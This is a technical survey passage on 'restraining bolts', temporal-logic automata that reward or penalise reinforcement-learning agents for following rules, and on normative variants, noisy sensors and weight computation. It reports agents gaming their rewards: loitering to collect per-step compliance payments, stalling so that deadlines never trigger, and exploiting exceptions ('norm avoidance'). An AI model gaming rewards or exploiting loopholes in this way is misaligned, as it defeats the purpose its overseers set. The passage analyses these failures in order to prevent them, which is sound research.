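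The learning algorithm was n-step Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates from the rewards of the next n steps. Training used n = 100 and a discount factor of γ = 0.999, and the agent chose a random action 20% of the time. An episode ended when the agent satisfied the formula, when no formula could still be satisfied, or when the agent reached a maximum number of actions.

Two Breakout agents trained with the same restraining bolt. One could move the paddle and fire straight up at the bricks, and trained for five minutes on a 4 × 6 wall of bricks. The other could hit the bricks only by bouncing the ball, and trained for an hour on a 4 × 5 wall. Both learned to clear the columns in order, by different means.

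Sapientino is based on an educational game for children aged five to eight, in which a small robot visits cells and beeps at each visit. The grid has three cells in each of seven colours. A robot that could move in all four directions learned the rule with two cells per colour and reached the full score of 14 visits in a three-minute experiment. A robot that had to turn before moving learned the rule with three cells per colour and reached the full score of 21 visits in an hour-long experiment.

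The published fragment of the Sapientino formula does not quite match the rule. For the first colour, it requires that the first beep be on a cell of that colour and that the robot visit no such cell twice. It also requires that, for at least one of the three cells, any visit be followed next by a visit to another cell of that colour. A cell that the robot never visits trivially meets this last condition, so a robot that beeps on one cell and then moves away satisfies the whole fragment, although the rule requires two visits. Since the robot scored 14, the software presumably used a stricter formula. But a bolt rewards whatever its formula requires, so a mistake like this can directly affect how the agent behaves.

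The party had two guests, two kinds of drinks and two kinds of snacks, which made four deliveries in all. The robot reached the full score of 4, and its policy satisfied the bolt after about a minute of simulation. The score counts deliveries, so it does not separately measure how often the robot gave alcohol to a minor while learning. The Sapientino robot's state representation was also reused for ten tasks in an environment modelled on Minecraft. The 2019 paper does not include those results, but the 2018 paper reports runs of 5 and 15 minutes in which two versions of the robot learned them all.

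The theorem's premise probably holds in Sapientino, where the robot's position determines the colour of the cell as long as the colours stay in place. It fails in Breakout because the agent does not see the bricks, and the automaton records which columns have been cleared but not which bricks remain in a partly broken one. With the same paddle, ball and automaton state, the ball may hit a brick in one case and fly through a gap in another. Even the agent's original task is not strictly an MDP over the features the agent sees. The theorem therefore does not guarantee optimality in Breakout, but the agent still learned to satisfy its simple rule, perhaps because updates over 100 steps depend less on the Markov property than one-step updates do.

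The time limit for each problem was chosen so that the agent would always find a policy consistent with the rule, although not necessarily an optimal one. The experiments therefore show that agents can learn these rules, but not how reliably they would do so within a limit set in advance. The paper does not compare the agent with one that observes the fluents directly, so it does not measure how much hiding them hampers the agent. It also does not compare the agent with one that receives the bolt's rewards without the automaton states, or with a different method of enforcing the rules.

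The 2018 paper includes the same Breakout and Sapientino tests and gives the reward-shaping details that the 2019 paper omits. The shaping potential rises as the automaton gets closer to an accepting state. If the 2019 experiments used the same potential and reset it at the end of each episode, the shaping did not change which policies were best.

All training took place in simulation. The simulator computed each state of the environment, and virtual sensors extracted the agent's features and the bolt's fluents from it. The designers intended to replace the virtual sensors with real ones afterwards. The simulator has to model everything that matters to the rule. Although the theory does not require anyone to specify how the agent's features relate to the fluents, whoever writes the simulator has to decide where the minors sit and whether they stay there, and the agent learns the relationship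 those decisions create.

### Imitation between different agents

A bolt can be built without a human-written formula. In *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020) used such a bolt to transfer a task from an expert agent to a learner with different sensors and actions. The expert can perform the task and tell good runs from bad ones, but it cannot describe its goal as a formula or a reward function.

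While the expert acts, the bolt's sensors record each run as a trace of fluents, and the expert marks the run as positive or negative. Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm (1987), which learns automata from queries and counterexamples, then builds a DFA that accepts the positive traces and rejects the negative ones. This DFA becomes the core of a new bolt, which trains the learner by rewarding it when the DFA is in an accepting state.

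Copying the expert's actions would not work, because the learner may not be able to perform them. In Breakout, the expert could fire at the bricks, while the learner could only bounce the ball. In Sapientino, the expert moved in four directions, while the learner had to turn first. In Minecraft, the expert could jump directly to any tool or resource, while the learner had to walk. None of these differences appear in the traces, which contain only fluents such as "a column has just been broken". The learner must still be able to bring about the same events, but nobody has to write down how its actions relate to the expert's.

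The experiment page, *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, explains how De Giacomo and colleagues checked their results. They used a known formula to label the expert's traces, learned a DFA from those traces, and trained the learner with it. They then ran the learner's policy alongside the DFA of the original formula to see whether that DFA reached an accepting state. They report that the traces were complete enough in all three environments for the learner to find the optimal policy.

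These tests were easy in one respect, because each task had only one positive trace once the steps at which no fluent was true were removed. The trace was red, green, blue in Sapientino and iron, wood, factory in Minecraft. A rule such as "exactly one drink and one snack for every guest" has many positive traces, because the robot can serve people in any order, and an expert that always follows the same route would show only one of them. According to the page, the learned DFA is also typically not the same as that of the original formula, though close enough. Where the two differ, the learner may receive a reward for breaking the rule or none for keeping it. The difference could be detected in these tests because the original formula was available, but someone who uses the method because they have no formula could not make that comparison.

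### When the bolt's own sensors are wrong

In the experiments, the simulator supplied correct labels. At a real party, a misjudged age could affect both signals the bolt sends. Verma, Shah and colleagues raise this problem for restraining bolts in *Perfect Observability is a Myth*. Their noisy bolt separates what it observes from the fluents in its formulas, and sorts the fluents by whether they have a high or low probability of being true.

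Even an accurate sensor can be unreliable about rare events. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, describe a sensor by its sensitivity, the probability that it detects an event that is present, and its specificity, the probability that it stays silent when the event is absent. In their example both are 0.99, and 2 of the 108 cells in a grid contain a coffee machine. If the sensor reports coffee, the probability that the agent has really found it is

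(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

By the same arithmetic, about one alarm in three would be false for a sensor that detects minors at a party where 2 of the 108 guests are minors.

Such errors persist in an automaton because each state depends on the one before. If the bolt wrongly registers a drink, the automaton for "exactly one drink" moves to "one", and the robot doesn't serve a guest who has had nothing. Missing an event can be worse. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) gives an example in which no reward machine reproduces the true rewards from the estimated labels. This can happen when two histories should earn different rewards but produce the same sequence of labels, because a deterministic machine must give them the same rewards.

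One remedy is to replace the single automaton state with a probability for each state. But Li and colleagues show that the obvious way of updating these probabilities can give badly wrong estimates. In their example, a mining robot cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite and estimates a 0.3 chance that a certain cell contains gold. If it treats every dig there as independent evidence, its estimate that it has found gold rises to 0.51 after two digs and approaches 1 with further digging. But the cell either contains gold or does not, so the estimate should stay at 0.3. In training, the robot did learn to dig repeatedly in one place. A bolt would make the same mistake if it estimated from camera images that a guest had a 0.3 chance of being a minor and then counted each drink as an independent risk of a violation.

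Li and colleagues compared three ways of tracking the machine's state. The first treats the most likely label at each step as true. The second updates probabilities as if the errors were independent. The third trains a model to predict the machine's state directly from the whole history, so it can learn that errors repeat. They tested these on the mining problem, two grid worlds with camera images and a simulated robot car, with eight runs each. Predicting the state directly worked well in every domain and performed nearly as well as an agent with access to the true labels. Taking the most likely label led one agent to drive through a red light in reverse, because its camera faced forwards and could not see the light's colour. A standard recurrent network, which had to learn its own memory without the machine, made little progress.

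The best method needs training data labelled with the true states of the particular machine, which may be hard to collect if some transitions are rare. The other two can use general-purpose classifiers. In 2024, the vision-language model GPT-4o, with no training on the traffic-light task, labelled its images almost as well as a classifier trained to do so.

Li and colleagues also assume that the agent receives the true rewards during training. A bolt that computes rewards from its own faulty labels violates this assumption, and its agent will learn the rule as those labels represent it. Training in simulation helps because a simulator has the true fluents. It can compute correct rewards from them while sending the agent automaton states based on deliberately noisy sensors. The agent can then learn how much to rely on those states before deployment, provided that the simulated errors resemble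 the real ones.

Parac and colleagues address the case where the machine is unknown. Their method, Prob-IRM, turns each noisy trace into several possible exact traces by sampling each label according to its probability. A logic-based learner then searches for a simple machine that fits most of them, with a smaller penalty for leaving out less certain traces. While the agent trains, the method tracks the probability of each machine state and learns a new machine when the current one no longer accounts for what has happened. In grid worlds and continuous environments with various levels of noise, it performed about as well as methods with a handwritten machine and better than a recurrent network.

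Prob-IRM assumes it is known for certain when an episode has ended and whether the agent reached the goal. The Prob-IRM paper considers this reasonable if a person supervises the task. The method also draws the labels for each step separately, so Li and colleagues' objection to assuming independent errors would seem to apply to it when a camera misjudges the same guest's age all evening.

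## Rewarding compliance or punishing violation

The restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues rewards an agent for making formulas true, which suits a task such as clearing bricks in order. But the ban on serving alcohol to minors is a norm, like a law or a rule of etiquette, and the hosts may also want to tell the robot what to do if a minor gets a beer anyway. Since 2024, a group at TU Wien has adapted bolts to norms, mainly by punishing violations instead of rewarding compliance.

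### How norms differ from other constraints

An agent can break a norm and the norm remains in force. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, takes this to be the main difference between norms and other constraints, whose violation makes a description of the system inconsistent. Norms also have conditions and exceptions, and some of them prescribe how to make up for a breach. Governatori's example is an invented privacy act with three rules:

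- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the collection.
- Nobody may collect medical information without being permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a firm without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction excuses collecting the personal information, but the firm never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information is still a violation.

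Governatori translated the act into LTL, with □ ("always") for prohibitions and ◇ ("eventually") for permissions. The firm's conduct satisfied all the resulting formulas, although it broke the law. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the translation was wrong, because permission to collect data does not mean that someone will eventually collect it. They wrote three LTL formulas that classify every possible course of events. A course of events is fully compliant if nobody ever collects anything without a court order. It is weakly compliant if someone illegally collects personal information but always destroys it later, and nobody illegally collects medical information. Everything else, including the firm's conduct, is a violation.

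### Why no formula states an obligation

Both sides were partly right, according to Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Let O(α|β) stand for "α is obligatory when β". They prove that no LTL formula can state this obligation and also be true of exactly the traces that comply with it:

1. Suppose there is such a formula, F, and take a trace that complies with O(α|β). Then F is true of the trace.
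2. The negation ¬F should state that α is not obligatory when β, which is a permission.
3. No one can violate a permission, so the trace complies with it too, and ¬F is also true of the trace.
4. F and ¬F cannot both be true, so there is no such formula.

The proof does not rely on traces being infinite, so it also applies to LTLf and LDLf. It assumes that truth must match compliance for permissions as well as obligations. If that requirement is dropped, a formula can still describe the traces on which the agent respects a norm. Neufeld and colleagues call such a formula a compliance specification. Its negation, the violation specification, is true of the traces on which the agent breaks the norm, and neither formula states what anyone ought to do.

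*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) specifies both compliance and violation for three kinds of obligation. A punctual obligation requires α at every step where β is true. A maintenance obligation begins when β is true and requires α at every step until a deadline δ. An achievement obligation also begins when β is true and requires α at least once before δ.

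| Obligation | Compliance specification | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | □(β → α) | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) |
| Maintenance | □(β → δ R α) | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
| Achievement | □(β → α R ¬δ) | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

R is the "release" operator. The formula δ R α is true if α holds up to and including the first step at which δ is true, or until the end of the trace if δ never becomes true.

At the party, "no alcohol for minors" is a punctual obligation. "Stay by the wall from the start of a speech until it ends" is a maintenance obligation, and "when a guest asks for water, serve it before the kitchen closes" is an achievement obligation. Under the achievement formula, water that arrives at the same step as the kitchen closes is too late. But if the trace ends before the kitchen closes, the robot has kept the obligation even if it never served the water. A designer who wants every request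 met by the end of the party should use □(*requested* → ◇*served*) instead.

### A merchant who is paid to wait

A compliance specification such as □(β → α) is true of every trace on which β never occurs. If a bolt rewards the agent at every step where the formula is true, the agent collects rewards for a norm that does not apply to it. In experiments by Neufeld and colleagues, agents prolonged their episodes to collect more of these rewards and got stuck in cycles.

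They illustrate the problem with a merchant who starts in a dangerous area, under attack by bandits. On the way to the market are a rock, which yields ore, and a tree, which yields wood. The merchant earns 50 for extracting a resource and 100 for each one delivered to the market. The norm forbids taking wood, and the bolt pays r at each step for the compliance specification □(*at_tree* → ¬*extract*). They compare three policies:

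- *Obey*: fight off the bandits, extract the ore, leave the tree alone and deliver the ore.
- *Disobey*: do the same, but also extract and deliver the wood.
- *Loiter*: keep trying in vain to escape from the bandits. After 15 attempts the damage reaches its maximum and the merchant loses 50.

With discount factor γ, they give these values:

Obey: 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)

Disobey: 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴

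Loiter: r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

Obeying beats disobeying if r > 50 + 100γ⁶, which is 103.1441 for γ = 0.9. It beats loitering if

r < (50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵) / (γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + … + γ¹⁴) ≈ 59.99

No r satisfies both conditions, so Neufeld and colleagues conclude that no reward for compliance can work here with this discount factor.

Their value for disobeying subtracts r at only one step, the one at which the merchant takes the wood. But once that has happened, the "always" formula is false for the rest of the trace and its automaton stays in a rejecting state. By the definitions in their own paper, the merchant should then lose r at every remaining step. The corrected calculation, which is not in the paper, gives disobeying the value

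50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + γ² + γ³)

Obeying is then better if r > (50 + 100γ⁶) / (1 + γ + … + γ⁵) ≈ 22.0. It is the best of the three policies for any r between 22.0 and 60.0, and loitering is still the best above 60.0.

This does not rescue the bolt, because the merchant can also loiter for a while and then obey. Suppose that failed escapes cost nothing until the fifteenth. A delay of k steps multiplies the merchant's earnings from the task, which are worth 75.4, by γᵏ, and adds k further payments of r. For every k, the delay is profitable if

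r > (50γ² + 100γ¹⁰)(1 − γ) / γ¹⁰ ≈ 21.6

This is below the 22.0 needed to protect the tree. With r = 40, the values are:

| Policy | Published accounting | Corrected accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Obey at once | 335.9 | 335.9 |
| Disobey | 377.3 | 280.6 |
| Loiter until the damage limit | 307.3 | 307.3 |
| Fail to escape 14 times, then obey | 385.3 | 385.3 |

Under the corrected accounting, a merchant with r = 40 leaves the tree alone but wastes 14 steps before delivering the ore. The bolt therefore enforces the norm, but the objection about loitering still holds.

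As with "exactly one drink", the incentive to wait comes from rewarding the agent at every step, and a single reward at the end removes it. In the merchant's case, obeying at once would be the best of the four policies if r were given on delivery and were above about 194.

### Normative restraining bolts

Neufeld and colleagues instead remove the per-step reward for compliance. A normative restraining bolt is a set of pairs (ψ, −r), where ψ specifies a violation and r is positive. The agent loses r when it breaks a norm and gets nothing for keeping it. They take the idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed obligations by assuming that failing to meet one necessarily brings a sanction.

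For the merchant, the violation specification is ◇(*at_tree* ∧ *extract*). If the bolt gives a one-time penalty r for taking the wood, obeying is worth 75.4 and loitering is worth −10.3, regardless of r. Disobeying is worth 143.0 − rγ⁴, so obeying is the best policy for any r above 103.1, however large.

A formula that starts with ◇ stays true once it has become true. Without a further change, a bolt would therefore punish the merchant at every step after the first violation, and a second violation would add no punishment. To prevent this, the automaton resets after each violation. For punctual and achievement obligations, it returns to its start state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the obligation is still in force. For example, if the robot leaves the wall during a speech, returning the automaton to its start state could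 erase its record that a speech is under way, and the robot could then wander about unpunished.

With resets, the bolt counts violations instead of evaluating a formula once. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan built the resets into the transitions of the product MDP and proved that a policy optimal for every norm at once minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm. Discounting makes later violations count for less, so an agent that cannot avoid a violation has a reason to delay it.

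Punishment can therefore also lead to loitering. In one of their maps, the merchant's only route to the market leads through a dangerous area. When the sole norm was a ban on such areas, the merchant circled near its home until the episode timed out. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) begins with a similar case from Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround*, in which a robot endlessly circles a selenium deposit because its orders and its duty to protect itself are in balance. The merchant's reason is simpler, since it can comply only by staying near home. Adding a suitably weighted second norm that required it to reach the market before sunset ended the loitering.

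**Exceptions.** A permission works as a reward that cancels a punishment. In one test, Neufeld and colleagues forbade the merchant to extract wood but permitted it if the merchant was carrying none. The bolt contained the pairs

(◇(*at_tree* ∧ *extract*), −100) and (◇(*at_tree* ∧ *extract* ∧ ¬*has_wood*), +100)

The first piece of wood thus brought no net penalty and any further piece brought a penalty of 100, and the trained merchant took wood exactly once. The reward and the penalty have to match, since a larger reward would give the merchant a net gain for using the exception. A designer could avoid having to match them by writing the exception into the prohibition, as ◇(*at_tree* ∧ *extract* ∧ *has_wood*), but separate pairs are easier to change. In the 2025 paper, the permission took effect only after 15 steps, and the merchant passed the first tree and took wood from the second.

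Norms often forbid an action regardless of its result, so the formulas of a normative bolt can mention actions as well as fluents. In the 2022 paper, formulas could refer only to states, so "extract wood" was expressed as "be at a tree and then at loose wood". Forbidding that sequence would also have stopped the merchant from walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood was already lying on the ground.

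The normative version also drops the separation between what the agent and the bolt perceive. Its labelling function computes the fluents from the agent's own state and, in the 2025 version, also from the action. This avoids the gap in De Giacomo and colleagues' theorem, but a party robot that cannot tell anyone's age would still need the original separation, with its difficulties.

### Duties that arise after a breach

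A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only after the agent has violated another obligation. The standard example is the "gentle murder": you ought not to kill, but if you do, you ought to kill gently. Such pairs are hard to express in a single formula. If the formula requires full compliance, the second obligation is redundant, because an agent that never kills cannot kill violently. If it requires only weak compliance, where keeping the second obligation makes up for breaking the first, the first is redundant, and the agent may kill any number of times as long as it does so gently.

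The 2022 paper demonstrates both failures with a "pacifist" merchant, which should avoid dangerous areas but must surrender its goods if bandits attack it in one. Under the formula for full compliance, the merchant could not leave home because every way out led through a dangerous area. Under the formula for weak compliance, the best path took the merchant through both dangerous areas on the map, and it gave up its goods.

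A normative bolt gives each obligation its own formula and weight. In the 2024 version, these were

(◇*at_danger*, −5) and (◇(*at_danger* ∧ *attack* ∧ ¬*unload*), −120)

A merchant that goes round a dangerous area loses nothing. It loses 5 if it enters for one step and hands over its goods, and 125 if it fights instead. The environment made the merchant keep moving towards the market, so it could not avoid the first dangerous area, where it gave up its goods. It then went round the second area, although the route through it had more resources. Without resets, it would have gone through the second area too, since after entering the first it would have lost 5 at every step anyway.

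The weight on the first obligation is small because the merchant already loses either its goods or another 120 when it enters a dangerous area, so a further 5 is enough to keep it away. The small weight does not mean that the obligation matters less. Neufeld and colleagues found both numbers by trial and error, and the later paper computes smaller ones that also work.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) have since tested the approach on a larger problem, the video game Pac-Man, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. They trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO. Pac-Man earns points by eating food pellets and, at certain times, can eat ghosts for 200 points each. A "vegan" norm forbade eating ghosts. A DQN agent ate 3.7 ghosts per game without any norms and 0.009 with the vegan norm, while its average score fell from 1,490 to 869.

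Adding a permission to eat the blue ghost raised the score to 1,214. The DQN agent then ate a blue ghost 1.9 times per game and the forbidden orange one only 0.05 times. A PPO agent ate a blue ghost only 0.7 times per game, probably because it had trouble telling the two ghosts apart.

Neufeld and colleagues gave Pac-Man a contrary-to-duty obligation to stand still for one turn after breaking the vegan norm by eating a ghost. They also added a "hungry" norm, an achievement obligation to eat a ghost before the score reached 100, which Pac-Man could meet only by breaking the vegan norm. The PPO agent ate 1.1 ghosts per game. It failed to eat one in time in 3.3% of games and failed to stand still afterwards 0.003 times per game. It had thus learned to break the vegan norm about once per game, as the hungry norm required, and then to stand still.

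### Norm avoidance

An agent can avoid punishment without serving a norm's purpose. If the violation specification is ◇(β ∧ ¬α), the agent can avoid a violation by preventing β. If the norm has an exception, the agent can create the conditions for that exception. For example, the merchant that may take wood only when it carries none could drop its load before every tree. It would still collect the 50 points for each extraction, and only the task's own penalty for unloading outside the market discourages this.

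A deadline that is never reached has the same effect. With the vegan and hungry norms but no duty to stand still, the DQN agent in the Pac-Man experiments missed the deadline for eating a ghost in 41% of games and ate an average of 0.09 ghosts per game. So in at least half of the games it neither ate a ghost nor violated the hungry norm, which is possible only if its score never reached 100. The averages do not show whether the agent stalled or ghosts caught it early, but in either case there was no violation for the bolt to punish.

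*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "norm avoidance" for keeping to the letter of a norm while exploiting loopholes to get around its purpose. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) develops the idea further. For example, during the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people adopted dogs because dog owners were allowed to go out for walks. Another example is a tram that is allowed to exceed the speed limit only when it is late, so it makes itself late by waiting at a stop to pick up more passengers, and then speeds.

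Someone who adopted a dog before the lockdown, or simply wanted one, has done nothing wrong, so the definition has to depend on how the exception arose. Alcaraz accepts the use of an exception if something other than the agent caused it and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal. Alcaraz also accepts it if the exception arose while the agent was pursuing a goal by compliant means and the agent could not have reached that goal without triggering it. The formal definition requires both conditions at once, but the examples make sense only if either is enough. Alcaraz holds machines to a stricter standard than people, on the grounds that people have a right to adopt a dog even if they only want to go outside, whereas artificial agents have no rights and should behave ideally.

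The proposed remedies replace the weighted sum of rewards with a strict order of priorities. The agent learns a separate Q-function for each concern. It keeps only the actions that are best for the first concern, then chooses among those by the second, and so on. One of the concerns is to avoid using exceptions for which the agent itself is responsible. An agent counts as responsible if another available action would have made the exception less likely. Alcaraz tested three such orders on six small deterministic problems:

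| Method | Priorities, highest first | Problems solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Task reward | 1 |
| Lex | No violations; no use of self-made exceptions; task reward | 4 |
| Lex-C | No violations; no use of self-made exceptions; reach goals; no use of any exception; task reward | 5 |
| Lex-O | As Lex-C, but allows a self-made exception that arose on a compliant path to a goal | 6 |

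All three methods made the tram leave on time. Lex failed in a case where a car was allowed to drive on the pavement because an obstacle blocked the road. The car had not caused the obstacle, so Lex let it use the pavement even though there was a detour. With Lex-C, the car took the detour.

Lex-C and Lex-O differed on only one problem, in which a household may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has used less than its optimal amount from a shared pool. Only Lex-O allowed the household to meet this condition by giving some to its neighbours and then buy from the grid. Alcaraz regards this as legitimate but accepts that others may disagree and prefer Lex-C, so the score of six out of six depends partly on a moral judgement. The methods also require information about when an exception applies and, for Lex-C and Lex-O, which transitions reach a goal.

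A bolt can punish a known form of avoidance directly. For the tram, the violation specification ◇(*overstayed* ∧ ◇*speeding*) covers waiting too long at a stop and speeding later. This specification needs a fluent that distinguishes a deliberate wait from a delay caused by, say, a passenger in a wheelchair. The approach works only for loopholes the designer has thought of.

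## Choosing the weights

Even a violation specification without loopholes has little effect if its weight is too small. The agent adds the bolt's penalty to its task reward, so it breaks the norm whenever the extra task reward from doing so exceeds the penalty. De Giacomo and colleagues gave no guidance on choosing the weight beyond matching it to the order of magnitude of the task rewards.

Choosing a penalty on the right scale is not precise enough for the merchant in the previous section. A penalty of 100 for taking wood is just below the 103.1 needed with γ = 0.9, so the merchant takes the wood.

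A very large penalty would work in that example, but in others it can make the agent neglect another norm or keep it from its task, as with the merchant that circled near its home to avoid danger. In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues found the weights by trial and error, which requires retraining the agent for every guess. A year later, they proposed computing the weights from a ranking of the norms.

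### Norms as separate objectives

An ordered normative restraining bolt consists of violation specifications and a strict ranking of them, without any numbers. Neufeld and colleagues treat learning with such a bolt as multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a list of rewards at each step instead of a single one. The list has one entry for each norm, which is −1 if the agent violates the norm at that step and 0 otherwise. The last entry is the task reward R. If Vᵢ is 1 when the agent violates norm i and 0 otherwise, the weighted sum for two norms is

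R − r₁V₁ − r₂V₂

This is the reward that an ordinary normative bolt with weights r₁ and r₂ would give, so only the weights are missing.

Formally, norms never conflict if, in every state, at least one action is optimal for all of them. Neufeld and colleagues prove that a single policy can then minimise the violations of every norm.

When norms conflict, the method applies them in order of rank. It first keeps the policies with the fewest expected discounted violations of the highest norm, then the policies among these with the fewest violations of the next norm, and so on. At least one policy always remains, and the method uses the task reward only to choose between policies that tie on every norm.

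### The smallest sufficient weights

Suppose a guest asks the party robot for water during a speech, when the robot is supposed to stay by the wall. The kitchen will close before the speech ends. Another guest wants a cocktail. The hosts rank serving the water in time above staying by the wall. Each delivery takes the robot away from the wall for one step, which counts as one violation. The task reward is 1 for the water and 2 for the cocktail, with no discounting.

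| Robot's choice | Task reward | Deadlines missed | Steps away from the wall | Return with weights 1.2 and 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay by the wall | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Serve the water | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.1 |
| Serve both drinks | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1.2 |
| Serve only the cocktail | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1.3 |

Without a bolt, the robot would serve both drinks. The ranking requires it to serve only the water, because that meets the deadline with the fewest steps away from the wall. Let r₁ be the weight of the deadline and r₂ the weight of the wall norm. Serving only the water scores higher than serving both drinks if 1 − r₂ > 3 − 2r₂, which means r₂ > 2. It scores higher than staying by the wall if 1 − r₂ > −r₁, which means r₁ > r₂ − 1. If it must score at least 0.1 higher than each alternative, the smallest sufficient weights are r₁ = 1.2 and r₂ = 2.1.

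Neufeld and colleagues automate this calculation in two stages. First, an algorithm called convex hull value iteration finds the policies that are optimal for at least one choice of positive weights. These policies include all four options in the table. The software then picks the policy that respects the ranking and solves a linear program that minimises the sum of the weights, subject to the condition that the chosen policy's weighted return exceeds that of every other policy by a small margin.

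In the party example, the wall norm gets a larger weight than the deadline norm, even though it ranks lower. The wall norm alone has to outweigh the reward for the cocktail, whereas the task reward for the water already encourages the robot to meet the deadline. If the hosts swapped the two weights because the deadline matters more to them, the robot would serve both drinks.

The same thing happened in the main test of the method. The merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid dangerous areas, although the only way to the market led through one. The computed weights were 15.5 for the sunset norm and 57.5 for the norm against entering dangerous areas. The merchant crossed the first dangerous area and went around the second, although crossing it would have brought more resources. A weight also depends on what the agent could earn by breaking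 the norm, so it does not measure the norm's importance.

The computed weights can be much smaller than those found by hand. For the pacifist merchant, they were 2.9 and 67.7 instead of 5 and 120.

Neufeld and colleagues also prove that with the computed weights, every optimal policy respects the ranking. The theorem covers only optimal policies, and Ciabattoni and Neufeld say in Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, that the guarantee holds as long as the agent learns optimal behaviour. The weights are specific to one environment, because a change in the rewards or transition probabilities can change which weights are sufficient.

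The computation takes a lot of time and memory. For the sunset example, a small grid with two norms, it ran for about 2.5 hours on one processor core and used up to 256 GB of memory. In the worst case, the first stage has to keep every deterministic policy. With four actions, there are about a million policies for 10 states and a trillion for 20, and each norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton.

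Value iteration also needs the transition probabilities, which restraining bolts were originally meant to work without. A designer who knows these probabilities and has computed the values of all the candidate policies could in principle use the right policy directly instead of training an agent to find it. The weights are more useful if the agent must later adapt to changes in the norms.

### Switching norms on and off

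The agent learns a separate Q-function for each norm and chooses actions by their weighted sum. It can therefore suspend a norm by setting its weight to 0, and reinstate it by restoring the weight. The designer may have to solve the linear program again, but does not have to repeat the computationally demanding first stage. Changing the weights let the merchant with the delayed permission to take wood start using that permission partway through an episode, without retraining. The computed weight of the ban and the reward for the permission were both 88.1.

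However, the new policy may not be optimal, a limitation that the paper does not discuss. Each stored Q-value estimates the results of taking an action now and then following the old policy. If the hosts lift a ban on wood, a merchant standing at a tree can see from its Q-values that it should take the wood. But a merchant far from any tree may see no reason to walk to one, because under its old policy it would not take the wood on arrival. Some further learning may be needed to correct this.

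### The car that stays in its garage

A strict ranking can have absurd results when the agent cannot rule out a violation. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. A strict ranking keeps the car in the garage forever, because the risk of a collision is zero there and above zero on the road. Similarly, a party robot that can never be fully certain of a guest's age would serve everyone juice.

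Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, express this kind of priority as an axiom called Safety First. Let c be an unacceptable outcome, such as a collision, and let p and q be any probability distributions over safe outcomes. For every ε > 0, the axiom requires that

εc + (1 − ε)p ≺ q

where ≺ means "is worse than". If p is a quick arrival and q is a day in the garage, the garage is better however small ε is.

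The axiom conflicts with continuity, an assumption of standard utility theory. If p is better than q and q is better than c, continuity requires some mixture of p and c to be exactly as good as q. Under Safety First, any mixture with even a tiny chance of c is worse than q, and p alone is better than q, so no mixture is equally good. As Shakerinava and colleagues explain, a single number cannot represent such preferences. Representing them requires a list of numbers compared in order of priority, as Melvin Hausner proved in 1954.

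Ordered bolts nevertheless enforce a strict ranking with finite weights, because a finite decision process has only finitely many deterministic policies. There is therefore a smallest nonzero difference between their expected numbers of violations, and a large enough weight makes even that difference outweigh the task reward. The axiom, however, covers every ε, and no finite weight is large enough for all of them.

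Suppose a trip is worth 1, a collision has probability ε and the weight is r. Driving is worth 1 − εr and parking is worth 0, so the car stays parked only if r > 1/ε. The weight must be above 1,000 if the risk is one in a thousand, and above a million if the risk is one in a million. A car with a fixed weight of 1,000 makes every trip with a risk below one in a thousand. A fixed weight therefore trades violations off against reward, and it leads to the same choices as a strict ranking only where the risks are large enough.

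An agent can also follow a ranking of objectives without any weights. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms in which the agent learns a Q-function for each objective. In each state, the agent keeps the actions whose value for the first objective is within a tolerance τ of the best, then compares those on the second objective, and so on. Skalse and colleagues prove that the tabular version converges to a policy that respects the ranking if, among other conditions, τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of two actions. A designer usually cannot know that gap in advance.

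A larger tolerance makes the ranking less strict. If a collision counts as −1 and τ = 0.001, the car may leave the garage for any trip with a collision risk of up to 0.001. It can accept a small loss at every decision, so the losses can add up. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the total discounted loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 for γ = 0.99.

A ranking also settles conflicts only between norms that the designer has included. If a guest collapses during the speech and no norm mentions emergencies, an ordered bolt still punishes the robot for leaving the wall. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) therefore introduces a value-based ordered bolt, which treats norms as expressions of human values and permits a violation when those values justify it.

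### Searching for weights

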